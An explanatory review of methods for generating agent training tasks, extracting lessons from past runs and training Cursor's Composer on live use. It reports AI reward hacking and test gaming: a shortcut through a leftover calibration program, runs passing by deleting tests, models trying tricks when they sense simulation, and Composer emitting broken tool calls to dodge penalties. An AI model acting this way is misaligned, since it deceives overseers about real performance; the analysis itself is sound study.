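A generated task can be much easier than its description suggests. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. In one of their tasks, an agent had to calibrate data from a radio telescope, but the first version of the environment included a program that did the calibration. The agent ran the program and passed the test without doing the work it was supposed to learn.

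The first stage looks for such shortcuts. A planning agent picks a kind of professional work that the collection lacks, and a research agent studies documentation, code and issue reports about it. A construction agent then writes an instruction, an environment, a reference solution, a verifier and a run configuration. The verifier is allowed to check only requirements that the instruction states or that an agent can discover in the environment.

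Next, an agent that did not help build the task attempts it, seeing only the instruction and the environment. A reviewer compares its trajectory with the intended work. If some of that work was already done in the environment, the construction agent rebuilds the task and a new attempt follows. In the telescope task, the construction agent removed the calibration program but kept the tools for inspecting data and measuring errors. The next agent had to write its own calibration and revise it when the errors were too high.

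Rebuilding can take several rounds. One task asked the agent to repair a message service after a network failure, including any application work the failure had interrupted. Several versions contained steps for recovering lost messages, but the agents never needed them because nothing had been lost. It took five rebuilds before the fault blocked a message that later work depended on.

The second stage lengthens tasks that passed the first. An agent adds requirements under the same goal, checks that the old solution doesn't already meet them, and makes the new work depend on earlier results. In a hotel-scheduling task, the first extension added travel times between venues, the second closed a hall, and the third made equipment a constraint. A mobile display became free at 16:30 but took 55 minutes to remove, transfer and install, so a workshop due to start at 17:15 had to move.

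The collection has 1,535 tasks from 25 professional fields. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the teacher, attempted each one twice, and a filter kept 2,852 of the 3,070 runs. The kept runs average 52.8 turns, with a median of 40. When the same teacher attempted 300 tasks from each of nine other collections, the highest average for any collection was 15.6 turns. Some of the extra length is waste, since in a sample of 100 tasks about 13% of the teacher's actions were exact repeats.

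### What training on the long runs achieved

Zou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to imitate these runs:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| AutomationBench, business software | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| VitaBench, consumer services | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| τ²-bench, airline support | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| τ²-bench, retail support | 84.9% | 87.5% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is only about 12 tasks, but two other Qwen models gained 13 and 15 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The teacher's runs used the same harness as the Terminal-Bench tests, so the models may have partly learned that harness's conventions. This can't explain all of the gains, because AutomationBench uses different tools.

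It's harder to tell which feature of the data helped. The ablations vary the teacher, the size of the model and the amount of data. Performance rose as the training set grew from 1,000 trajectories to all 2,852, with no sign of levelling off. The teacher comparison covers only the runs two teachers produced, not the students trained on those runs. No experiment leaves out the rebuilding or the lengthening, or trains on an equal number of turns from short tasks, so a simpler pipeline with the same teacher might have done nearly as well.

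The claim of data efficiency does not settle this either. The trained model scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while Terminal-Universe-27B, which has the same base model, scored 52.8% using more than ten times as many trajectories. But the difference is less than three tasks, and the trajectory counts don't account for the length of each trajectory.

The trained model did better than the untrained one on all four research problems with a 12-hour limit, though each model had only one run per problem. In one problem, the agent had to combine measurements of a scene from several viewpoints. The untrained model scored its result by how closely it matched the first view, got a high score and stopped after 12 minutes. The trained model found that this measure rewarded copying one view, began testing on views it had left out, and used the full 12 hours. Its reconstruction scored 78 out of 100 on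 the hidden test, compared with 48 for the untrained model's.

### Finding weak spots during training

A fixed collection can't respond to what the agent has learned. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvolve*, start with about 100 tasks, which a larger model, Qwen3-Max, writes after exploring the environment. The agent attempts each task eight times and learns from the results with GRPO. CoEvolve looks for three signals in these runs:

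- *Forgetting*: the agent fails a task that it completed in a recent attempt.
- *Boundary*: some of the eight attempts succeed and others fail.
- *Rare*: a run contains a pattern of actions that makes up less than, say, 5% of those seen so far.

The forgetting signal can't distinguish lost ability from bad luck. Suppose an agent has a constant 80% chance of completing a task and CoEvolve stores the agent's last five attempts. The next attempt will trigger the signal with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.2⁵), or about 20%, even though the agent has forgotten nothing. The signal may still be useful, because it points to tasks the agent can't yet do reliably.

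For each flagged run, Qwen3-Max reads the trajectory and describes what went wrong. Guided by that description, it explores the environment again and turns what it finds into a new task with a proposed solution. One original task in BFCL, a test of function calling, was to copy and rename a file. A generated task was to create a file with some text, copy it and confirm that the two files matched.

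Another agent then carries out the proposed solution. CoEvolve adds the task to the training set if this succeeds or earns a positive reward, and normally repeats the process every ten training steps. Without this check, a Qwen3-4B agent's score on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for email, music and other services, dropped from 35.7% to 27.4%, slightly below its score when trained with no new tasks. But the check also excludes any task that the checking agent can't get a reward on, which probably limits how hard the training tasks can become.

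### How much the new tasks help

The headline gains of 16 to 19 points compare CoEvolve with untrained models. Most of that comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on the initial generated tasks, as a comparison with GRPO alone shows:

| Model | AppWorld, GRPO | AppWorld, CoEvolve | BFCL, GRPO | BFCL, CoEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.8% | 28.0% | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.6% | 35.7% | 58.0% | 63.0% |
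| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.8% | 54.8% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

Some of the remaining gain comes from having more tasks. For Qwen3-4B, the average over both benchmarks was 43.3% with the initial tasks, 45.4% after adding tasks from random exploration, and 49.4% when the signals guided the exploration. The signals therefore account for about 4 of the 28 points gained from training. Removing the forgetting signal lowered the score by 4.2 points, and removing either of the others lowered it by about 2.

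These differences are small enough for chance to matter. On BFCL, the Qwen3-4B agent scored 62%, 58%, 63%, 57.5% and 58% when CoEvolve wrote new tasks every 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, respectively. Three of these five settings did no better than GRPO alone, and there is no obvious reason why writing tasks every 2 or 10 steps should help when every 5 steps doesn't. Random variation between training runs is a likely explanation, and reporting the best setting would then exaggerate the gain. The AppWorld result looks more reliable, since the agent beat GRPO by at least 5 points at all three frequencies Yang and colleagues tried.

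CoEvolve also checks whether its method merely passes on a stronger model's knowledge. When Qwen3-4B itself explored and wrote the tasks, the signals still raised its BFCL score from 53.0% to 56.5%. With the strongest explorer, they raised it from 58.0% to 63.0%. Finding and fixing weak spots added only about 10% to the training time, so even a modest gain may be worthwhile.

None of this shows that the method works for long tasks, because Yang and colleagues stopped every run after 30 steps and most of the generated BFCL tasks take fewer than ten turns.

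### A fixed collection and a moving one

Developers can inspect TerminalHorizon's tasks before training, use them for several models and trace a fault to its source. But the teacher produces the runs, so they aren't on-policy and show the teacher's mistakes instead of the student's. CoEvolve starts from the student's own failures, but its training set depends on the agent, so two agents trained this way practise on different tasks.

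This also makes progress during training hard to measure. Suppose an agent improves from 50% to 70% on 100 original tasks, and CoEvolve adds 100 harder ones on which it succeeds 30% of the time. The average over the training set is still 50%. To see the improvement, developers need a separate, fixed test that isn't used to choose or write new tasks. Saving the task set with each model checkpoint would also let them check later which tasks the agent had trained on. Yang and colleagues recommend continuous auditing and human oversight where safety matters, because otherwise the system determines what enters training without human review.

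### What filtering for success throws away

The simplest way to clean a collection is to keep only successful runs, as Kang and colleagues did for the ordinary tasks in SATraj-OS. This over-represents easy tasks. If a teacher attempts as many easy tasks as hard ones and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, the successful runs will include nine easy tasks for every hard one. The filter also discards runs that made a good diagnosis but fell just short of a repair, and keeps runs that passed by deleting the tests.

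Zou and colleagues instead had GPT-5.6 Luna read each trajectory without seeing its reward. It rejected runs that relied on leaked answers, bypassed the rules or kept ignoring feedback, but could keep a failed run that contained useful work. On the sample of 100 tasks, the teacher succeeded only half the time. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 1,535 runs failed. The filter removed only 218 runs, so at least 46% of the training data would be failed runs.

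We don't know whether this is better than keeping only successes, because Zou and colleagues didn't train a model on successes alone. A student model that imitates a failed run learns the wrong actions along with the right ones. The filter also depends on its judge to recognise flawed runs, and the models that Rahman and colleagues tested were poor at this. One compromise would be to keep failed runs as context but train only on the steps that a reliable check had approved.

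### Training tasks that resemble the test

If a generated task copies a benchmark task, a higher score may reflect memory instead of skill. Zou and colleagues compared their 1,535 task descriptions with 3,251 from the benchmarks. No pair shared 13 consecutive words. They also measured the overlap in five-word phrases with the Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of such phrases in the two descriptions. This is the share of all the distinct phrases that appear in both, and its highest value was 0.006. GPT-5.6 Luna then read the 190 most suspicious pairs and found no copies.

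This practically rules out direct copying of the descriptions, but not reworded copies. The researchers chose the 190 pairs, out of about five million possible ones, by shared words and phrases, so a thorough paraphrase could have escaped review. The comparison also leaves out the files in the environments and the solutions. The teacher may also have been trained on Terminal-Bench tasks and passed on what it learned through its runs, which comparing task descriptions would not reveal.

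CoEvolve has a more basic overlap, because it generates its training tasks in the same simulated apps and tools used for testing. Most generated tasks were only moderately similar to the test tasks, but a few on BFCL were nearly identical. These close copies probably don't explain the gain, because the agent scored 56.5% whether Yang and colleagues trained it only on the tasks most similar to the test or only on the least similar ones.

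Familiarity with the apps may matter more. Training on BFCL raised an agent's AppWorld score only from 16.7% to 19.0%, while an agent trained on AppWorld reached 35.7%. Training on AppWorld transferred better, raising the BFCL score from 26.5% to 45.0%, but an agent trained on BFCL reached 63.0%. Practising in the same apps is reasonable if the agent will work in them, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how well it will perform in unfamiliar software.

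### Copying the environment and tracking its data

CoEvolve gives its explorer a written account of a failure. Starting the explorer from the failed state might reveal more, but that requires copying everything the agent was using. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Python program connected to a database. If the system copies only the program, all branches share one database, and changes made in one branch affect the others. If it copies only the database, the program may hold outdated information about the tables.

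Current databases handle this badly. Ang and colleagues tested five of them on workloads in which agents repeatedly copy a state, change it and evaluate the result. None finished the benchmark. In a 1,000-step search, Neon completed 3% before reaching its limit on simultaneous branches, and DoltgreSQL completed 17% in two hours.

Copying files and memory looks more manageable. The researchers' own tool, Chkpt, saved 1 GB of both in 1.46 seconds, while an existing method took 8.84 seconds. At those speeds, 1,000 snapshots would take about 24 minutes instead of almost two and a half hours. These results are preliminary, and external services would still need versions that can be rolled back or simulated replacements.

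Whether a trajectory counts as private also depends on what the environment can track. Suppose an agent asks for a department's total travel expenses, then for the total without one employee. The agent may be allowed to see each total, but subtracting one from the other gives that employee's expenses. A trajectory with both totals therefore contains private information, even though a filter checking one observation at a time would find none.

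Ang and colleagues propose *data flow control*, which sets rules for how data may be combined and where the results may go. Inside a database, their system enforces these rules by adding them to each query, with almost no slowdown. Leading language models were much worse at enforcement, with an F1 score of only 0.4 when asked whether queries broke a simple rule. But an agent also moves data through files, prompts and other programs, and tracking it across all of them remains an open problem. Until someone solves it, a stored run's privacy label will depend partly on judgement about what its contents reveal together.

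## ReasoningBank and the extraction of lessons from past runs

TerminalHorizon and CoEvolve improve an agent by changing its model's weights. A developer who can't do that can use *experience extraction*, which means having a language model condense past runs into written lessons and adding them to later prompts, as DataElf did with Safactory's skills. ReasoningBank, built by researchers at Google and two universities, extracts lessons from failures as well as successes. It raised the success rate on a set of web tasks by 5 to 8 percentage points, but most of those tasks took fewer than ten steps, and its lessons depend on a judge that is often wrong.

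The idea goes back to two systems from 2023. In Reflexion, an agent that failed a task wrote a critique of its attempt and read it before trying again. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, saved working programs in a library of skills and reused them for harder goals.

### From a finished run to a stored lesson

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, gave agents a stream of tasks, with an empty memory at the start and no access to the correct answers. Each task then goes through a cycle:

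1. *Judge.* After the run, the agent's own model reads the request, the trajectory, the final web page and the agent's answer, and decides whether the run succeeded.
2. *Extract.* The model writes up to three lessons. For a success it explains why the approach worked, and for a failure it looks for the cause and a way to prevent it. Its instructions tell it to avoid details of particular websites or requests.
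3. *Store.* The system saves the lessons with the request and the full trajectory. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.
4. *Retrieve.* When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar past request and adds the lessons from that run to the agent's prompt. At each step, the agent has to say whether it wants to use them before it acts.

The new run produces more lessons, so the memory grows with every task.

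To compare requests, the system turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of a new request q and a past request e is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings,

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖),

which is close to 1 for requests with nearly the same meaning. The comparison ignores everything that happened during the past run.

In one of the researchers' examples, a shopping agent typed an imprecise search query, got a long list full of irrelevant products and failed. The model identified the query as the cause and stored advice about better search terms and filters. An item of this kind might read as follows (the wording is illustrative):

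| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Narrow the search before browsing |
| Description | Use specific terms and filters when a search returns too many products. |
| Content | A broad query buries the right product among irrelevant ones. Add the product type to the query, then set the category and price filters before opening any result. |

Suppose a later user asks for the cheapest waterproof jacket. The request resembles the earlier one, so the system adds this item to the prompt. The agent decides the item applies, sets the filters first, and then has only a few products to compare.

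The ReasoningBank paper describes a similar real case, in which an agent had to buy the cheapest of the best-rated men's shoes with at least five reviews. Without memory, the agent struggled to find the filter for men's products and took 29 steps. With memory, it cited a stored item about filtering by category and took 10 steps.

### Gains on web and coding tasks

Ouyang and colleagues ran most of their tests on WebArena, which has working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. They compared ReasoningBank with Synapse, which stores whole runs as examples, and AWM, which extracts reusable workflows. Both of these older methods learn only from successes. The table gives success rates on 684 tasks.

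| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank | Average steps, without and with ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% | 9.7 and 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% | 8.8 and 7.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% | 8.0 and 7.3 |

All three methods used the same retrieval and storage, so the differences between them should come from what they extracted. Each success rate has a standard error of about 2 points. Chance could account for much of the gain with Claude, but it probably wouldn't produce gains with all three models.

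The evidence that lessons transfer between websites is weaker than Ouyang and colleagues suggest. They point to a notable gain on tasks that span several sites, but WebArena has only 29 of these. Compared with no memory, ReasoningBank solved one more of them with two of the models and two more with the third. On Mind2Web, which also tests unfamiliar kinds of websites, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right action in 36.6% of steps with ReasoningBank, up from 31.9%. It still completed only 1.6% of those tasks without a wrong step, up from 1.0%.

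SWE-bench Verified is closer to long-horizon work. With ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate there rose from 34.2% to 38.8%, or 23 more repairs out of 500, and its average run shortened from 30.3 steps to 27.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 54.0% to 57.4%, or 17 more repairs, and its average run shortened from 21.1 steps to 19.8.

Most of ReasoningBank's benefit comes from successful runs. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failed runs to AWM's input lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because a workflow copied from a failed run repeats the failure.

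The memory raised total token use by only about 4%, because shorter runs offset some of the extra tokens used for judging and extraction.

The researchers also tried making several attempts at each task. The model compares the attempts before it writes any lessons, which should make it easier to see which decisions mattered, and it picks the attempt it considers best. On the shopping tasks, going from one attempt to five raised success from 49.7% to 55.1% with memory and from 39.0% to 42.2% without it. A single attempt with memory succeeded more often than five attempts without it, using about a fifth of the compute.

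Extracting lessons from each attempt separately gave 52.4%, so the comparison added 2.7 points, or five tasks. At least one of the five attempts succeeded on 62.1% of the tasks, so the model overlooked a correct attempt on 7% of them. A better judge, which Scout is meant to be, could catch some of these.

### Whole runs and mined guidelines

A short lesson leaves out most of what happened, so some researchers store the run itself. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) saved an agent's successful runs on training tasks and showed it relevant parts of them before each decision. The success rate rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation), from 55% to 64% on a puzzle game and from 75% to 79% on database queries. These gains were about as large as those from allowing the agent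 two or three attempts per task.

Synapse also stores whole runs, yet it gained only 1 to 2 points on WebArena. Several differences from Sarukkai and colleagues' agent could explain this. Their agent learned from the environment which runs had succeeded, whereas the WebArena agents relied on a judge that could be wrong. Their agent also looked for new examples at every step instead of once per task, and household chores probably repeat more closely than web tasks do.

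Chance also affects the results. Sarukkai and colleagues built five databases for the query tasks in the same way, and some worked noticeably better than others. Early runs serve as examples for later ones, so the effects of a good or bad start tend to compound. Ouyang and colleagues don't report a comparable spread for their main results, so it is hard to tell how much those results depended on the order of the tasks.

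Even a genuine success can be a bad example if the agent made poor decisions along the way. To find such runs, Sarukkai and colleagues calculate a value for each stored run τ,

Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢfᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ fᵢ(τ),

where fᵢ(τ) is how often the agent retrieved the run during later task i, and oᵢ is 1 if it completed that task and 0 if not. If the agent retrieves a run four times in a task it completes and six times in one it fails, Q is 4/10, or 0.4.

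The method then keeps the run with the highest Q for each training task. Comparing runs within a task matters because an example from a hard task tends to be retrieved for other hard tasks, so it gets a low Q even if it helps. This selection and a step that periodically replaces the worst database with a copy of the best together raised success to 93% on ALFWorld and 82% on the database queries. The method requires building several databases, which multiplies the work of collecting runs.

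ALTK-Evolve, part of IBM's Agent Lifecycle Toolkit, extracts short guidelines from trajectories, much as ReasoningBank does. Its developers collected one earlier run on AppWorld's training and development tasks, then gave the agent the five most relevant guidelines for each new task. They report that the share of scenarios the agent completed rose from 50.0% to 58.9%, where completing a scenario means completing every variant of it. The largest gain was on hard scenarios, from 19.1% to 33.3%. These percentages match a test of 56 scenarios. If that was the size, the agent went from 28 completed scenarios to 33, with three of the five extra in the hard group, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

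### Replaying past searches

In September 2026, researchers at Google and two universities published *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses old runs quite differently. The paper studies long searches in which an agent makes hundreds of attempts at a task such as writing a faster program. A separate program, the exploration policy, decides which attempts to develop further, how many to run in parallel and when to stop. Testing a new policy normally requires another expensive search.

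Dream-RSI tests new policies on recorded searches instead. Each search produces a tree of scored attempts. A new policy chooses its own path through that tree, and the system reveals the stored score of each attempt the policy selects. An agent revises the policy's code several times, and the version that does best on the recorded trees controls the next real search.

Leaving aside a small penalty for running attempts one after another, the score of a policy on one tree is

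V = (1/B) Σⱼ (aⱼ − aⱼ₋₁)(B − nⱼ).

B is the number of attempts in the tree, nⱼ is the number the policy has used, and aⱼ is the best score it has found by then divided by the best score in the tree, with a₀ = 0. Suppose a tree has 100 attempts. A policy that takes 20 attempts to find a solution 80% as good as the best, and 60 to find the best, scores (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40)/100 = 0.72. A policy that finds nothing useful before reaching the best solution after 60 attempts scores 0.40.

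An agent can generate new continuations from Safactory's snapshots, but a replay shows only what an earlier search already found. Replays are therefore more useful for learning which attempts to skip than where to look for new solutions.

The results against a fixed policy were mixed. On two GPU programs, Dream-RSI matched the fixed policy's speed with roughly half as many attempts, and on two others it found programs 1.4 and 2.1 times as fast. On three mathematical problems, it did better once, tied once and did slightly worse once. In a search for faster statistical software with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cut the average running time from 3,587 to 2,931 milliseconds, using 317 attempts instead of 550. But the average fell only because of a large improvement on one of the six test datasets, and the software was slower on the other five.

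Dream-RSI also improved a harness for Claude Opus 4.8, raising the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 72.5% to 80.9%. The search compared harnesses on the same 89 tasks used for the final score, so part of the gain may come from picking a harness that suited those tasks. Zheng and colleagues didn't run a fixed policy for comparison because they estimated that another search would cost over $100,000.

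In one experiment, they summarised earlier searches as advice and put it in the agent's prompt. On the one GPU program they tried, this lowered final performance under both the fixed and the learned policy, perhaps because the advice narrowed the search. If so, written lessons may work better for tasks with an established method, such as finding an order on a shopping site, than for searches for something new.

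### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested how much written procedures help on 87 professional tasks in fields such as finance and engineering. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness. With skills written by people (called curated skills), the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills:

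| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Good written guidance can evidently help a lot, and the agents did worse with guidance they wrote themselves. But they wrote these skills from the instructions and files before solving the task, with no past runs to learn from. *SkillGenBench* (2026) adds that the agent wrote each skill for one known task and used it immediately. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can write useful instructions from what it already knows, whereas ReasoningBank extracts lessons from past runs.

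In one task, the agent had to calculate the mass of a scanned object. Its self-written skill wrongly stated that the scan was in millimetres and supplied a script to convert the units. In both trials, the agent using the skill ran the script without questioning it and got a mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the verifier to also accept answers based on millimetres, so the task was more ambiguous than the failure suggests.

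The clearest success for a self-written skill came from one that described the exact faults in the program and what the verifier would check. It was an answer key for that task and would have been little use on another.

Errors like the wrong unit may not explain most of the drop. In 10 of 12 trajectories that Li and colleagues audited from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills. Errors in an unopened skill can't affect the agent's work, so those runs should have gone about as well as runs without skills. They chose these trajectories for their extreme results, so agents may have used the skills more often in other runs. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that the agent needed for the task.

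SkillsBench scores in different papers may differ for reasons unrelated to the methods. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that some tasks, skills and environments had changed between versions of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a loss of only 1.3 points for self-written skills, but that figure comes from an earlier version.

Testing and revising the skills seems to make a big difference. In *Skill∞* (2026), which used GPT-6 Luna in Codex, automatically optimised skills gave a success rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for curated skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for self-written skills without this optimisation. This is good evidence that people don't have to write the skills. But the optimised skills were specific to each task, so it is unclear how much they would help on a different one.

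### Wrong, outdated and misplaced lessons

ReasoningBank never checks a lesson after storing it, so a mistake by the judge can affect later tasks. On the shopping tasks, the judge was right about only 72.7% of runs. Suppose an agent is asked for the date of a customer's first purchase and checks only the recent orders. The answer looks complete, and a judge without access to the correct date may accept it. ReasoningBank would then store the shortcut as a successful strategy.

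Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the judge's accuracy matters by replacing its verdicts with correct ones and then reversing a chosen share at random. Success rates were similar when 70%, 80% or 90% of the verdicts were correct, and slightly higher when all were. Random errors are probably less harmful than a real judge's errors, though, because a real judge may accept the same shortcut every time and fill the memory with lessons that support it.

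The judge's errors also matter more on hard tasks. If the judge is right 72.7% of the time for successes and failures alike, and the agent succeeds on half of its tasks, 27% of the runs labelled successful are really failures. With the same judge and an agent that succeeds on 10% of its tasks, as one might on very long tasks, the share is 77%, so most of the agent's "successful strategies" would come from failed runs.

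A correct lesson can also go out of date. If a shop moves its order history to another page, advice about the old page will send the agent to the wrong place. ReasoningBank adds new lessons without removing old ones, so it could retrieve either version. This problem wouldn't appear in WebArena, because its websites stay the same throughout the test. A developer could record the website or program version with each lesson and stop using the lesson after that version changes, although site owners don't always announce changes.

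Retrieval can bring up a sound lesson in the wrong situation. For example, a customer returning a jacket and an employee processing that return make similar requests but use different pages. Retrieval can also miss a useful lesson in a long task, where the agent may need advice that has little to do with the original request. Advice to test null values becomes useful once the agent starts editing a login function, perhaps forty steps into a larger job. ReasoningBank retrieves lessons only at the start, so it would probably miss this one, while a system that searches at every step could find it.

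Retrieving extra lessons as a precaution can make the agent less successful. On the shopping tasks, success fell from 49.7% with lessons from one past run to 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. With four, the agent still did better than with no memory, but the gain was only half as large as with one. Similarly, curated skills in SkillsBench added 18 to 19 points on tasks that came with up to three skills but only 10 points on tasks with four or more, though those tasks may also differ in other ways.

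*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) studied more directly how agents choose skills. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to pick out the curated skills from among irrelevant ones, and dropped further when they had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. When the collection didn't include the curated skills, agents did little better than with no skills. A large library is therefore of limited use unless it contains a skill that closely fits the task and the agent can find it.

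Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *ExpGuard* that some lessons are dangerous as well as unhelpful, because an instruction planted by an attacker can survive extraction.

Testing each lesson before keeping it is one safeguard, but it takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a lesson raises success from 50% to 55%, a developer would need about 1,600 independent runs with it and 1,600 without. Regularly testing the whole memory on a fixed set of tasks is more practical. If the score falls, the developer can trace suspect lessons back to the trajectories they came from, which ReasoningBank stores alongside them.

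## Cursor's Composer, a model trained on live use

ReasoningBank improves an agent while it works, without changing the model's weights. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, updates the weights of its own coding model, Composer, based on how users react to its work. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. The company reports small improvements, but Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work.

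### A new version every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method, which they call real-time reinforcement learning, in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. It works as follows:

1. Cursor serves a model checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting that chooses a model for them.
2. The editor records how users respond, and the company collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
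3. Software turns the responses into rewards.
4. The trainer adjusts the model's weights.
5. The new version takes a set of tests, and Cursor deploys it if they show no significant regression.

One of the tests is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Its requests are often short and ambiguous, and a solution may require changing hundreds of lines across many files.

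Fast deployment matters because users work with the same version that is being trained. If deployment took a week, the trainer would have to either wait or learn from stale data. Jackson and colleagues say the rewards are so noisy that each update already needs a large batch. Data from older versions would make learning harder still, and could push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Keeping the data fresh wastes GPU time. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live training leaves GPUs idle for long periods. The other guest was Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure.

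The five-hour cycle also works best for short tasks. Most users currently respond within an hour of an edit, but they can't respond to the result of an eight-hour task within the cycle in which it began. The reward also can't account for edits that users delete the next morning. Cassano expects to lengthen the cycle as tasks get longer.

### Why use real users?

Composer does most of its reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments. These can closely match a real computer, but the person giving instructions is much harder to simulate. A developer might ask for a faster login page, look at the agent's change and only then mention that the database is the slow part. A model playing the developer might accept the first change, and the agent would learn to satisfy that model. Live training avoids this error because the feedback comes from the agent's real users. Cassano adds that models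 can sometimes tell that an environment is simulated and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

One big advantage of simulation is that the agent can attempt the same task many times. Dzhulgakov mentions 16 or 128 attempts, compared with one for a live request. With only one attempt, GRPO has no group average to compare it with.

The trainer therefore needs another comparison, such as the average over all requests. Suppose half of the requests are easy, with 95% of edits kept, and half are hard, with 30% kept. The overall average is 62.5%, so a kept edit on an easy request scores 0.375 above average, even though the model nearly always gets those right. The variance of rewards around the overall average is about 1.8 times the variance around the average for each kind of request. Larger batches can compensate for the extra variance, which is one reason live training needs so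 much data.

Composer has to be good before live training starts, because a bad live run wastes a developer's time, whereas a bad simulated run wastes only some computing time. If it isn't good enough, people will stop using it and Cursor will lose their feedback. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage a "cherry on top" of the simulated training.

### Small gains and large samples

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an *A/B test*, which assigns users or requests at random to two versions and compares the results:

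| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and nobody outside it has checked them. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If users kept half of the edits before and the change is relative, they now keep about 51.1%. The second result is harder to interpret because latency also fell, and people may complain less when answers arrive sooner, even if the code is no better.

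Still, live traffic makes it possible to detect changes this small. To compare two versions with success rates near p and find a difference of d, each version needs about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

independent cases. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a one-point change around 50%, this gives 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.0001 = 39,200 cases per version. A service with a million suitable requests a day could collect enough for both versions in two hours. With a benchmark of 500 tasks, run once per version, the same formula gives a detectable difference of about 9 points, though comparing the versions task by task would lower that somewhat.

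Requests from the same user tend to resemble each other, so the number of requests needed is higher. If the test assigns whole users to a version, each user makes 20 requests, and outcomes for the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many requests, or about 114,000 per version.

Cursor first used live training on Tab, its model for suggesting code as people type. In 2025, Cursor reported that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is relative, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw about a fifth fewer. This is an improvement for anyone who finds bad suggestions distracting, but it doesn't mean Tab wrote more useful code.

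Other developers run the A/B test before release. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's edit suggestions and tests each new model offline, then on its own staff, then in online A/B experiments. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open-source system for training on accepted and rejected code completions, also advises deploying a new model only if it wins an A/B test.

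A five-hour cycle leaves little time for that, and very small losses would be hard to catch anyway, because detecting a drop of 0.1 points takes almost four million cases per version. Fifty such drops, one per cycle, would add up to 5 points in about ten days. Comparing the newest version with one from a month ago would catch the accumulated loss, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether Cursor does this.

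### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two kinds of reward hacking. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1, and a genuine attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time. The expected reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, whereas a broken call carried no penalty. Broken calls never appeared in the training data, but training could still encourage them, probably because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one. Each failure made a genuine attempt at similar tasks less likely, so other actions became more likely, including broken calls, which were never penalized.

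Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt is again the better choice.

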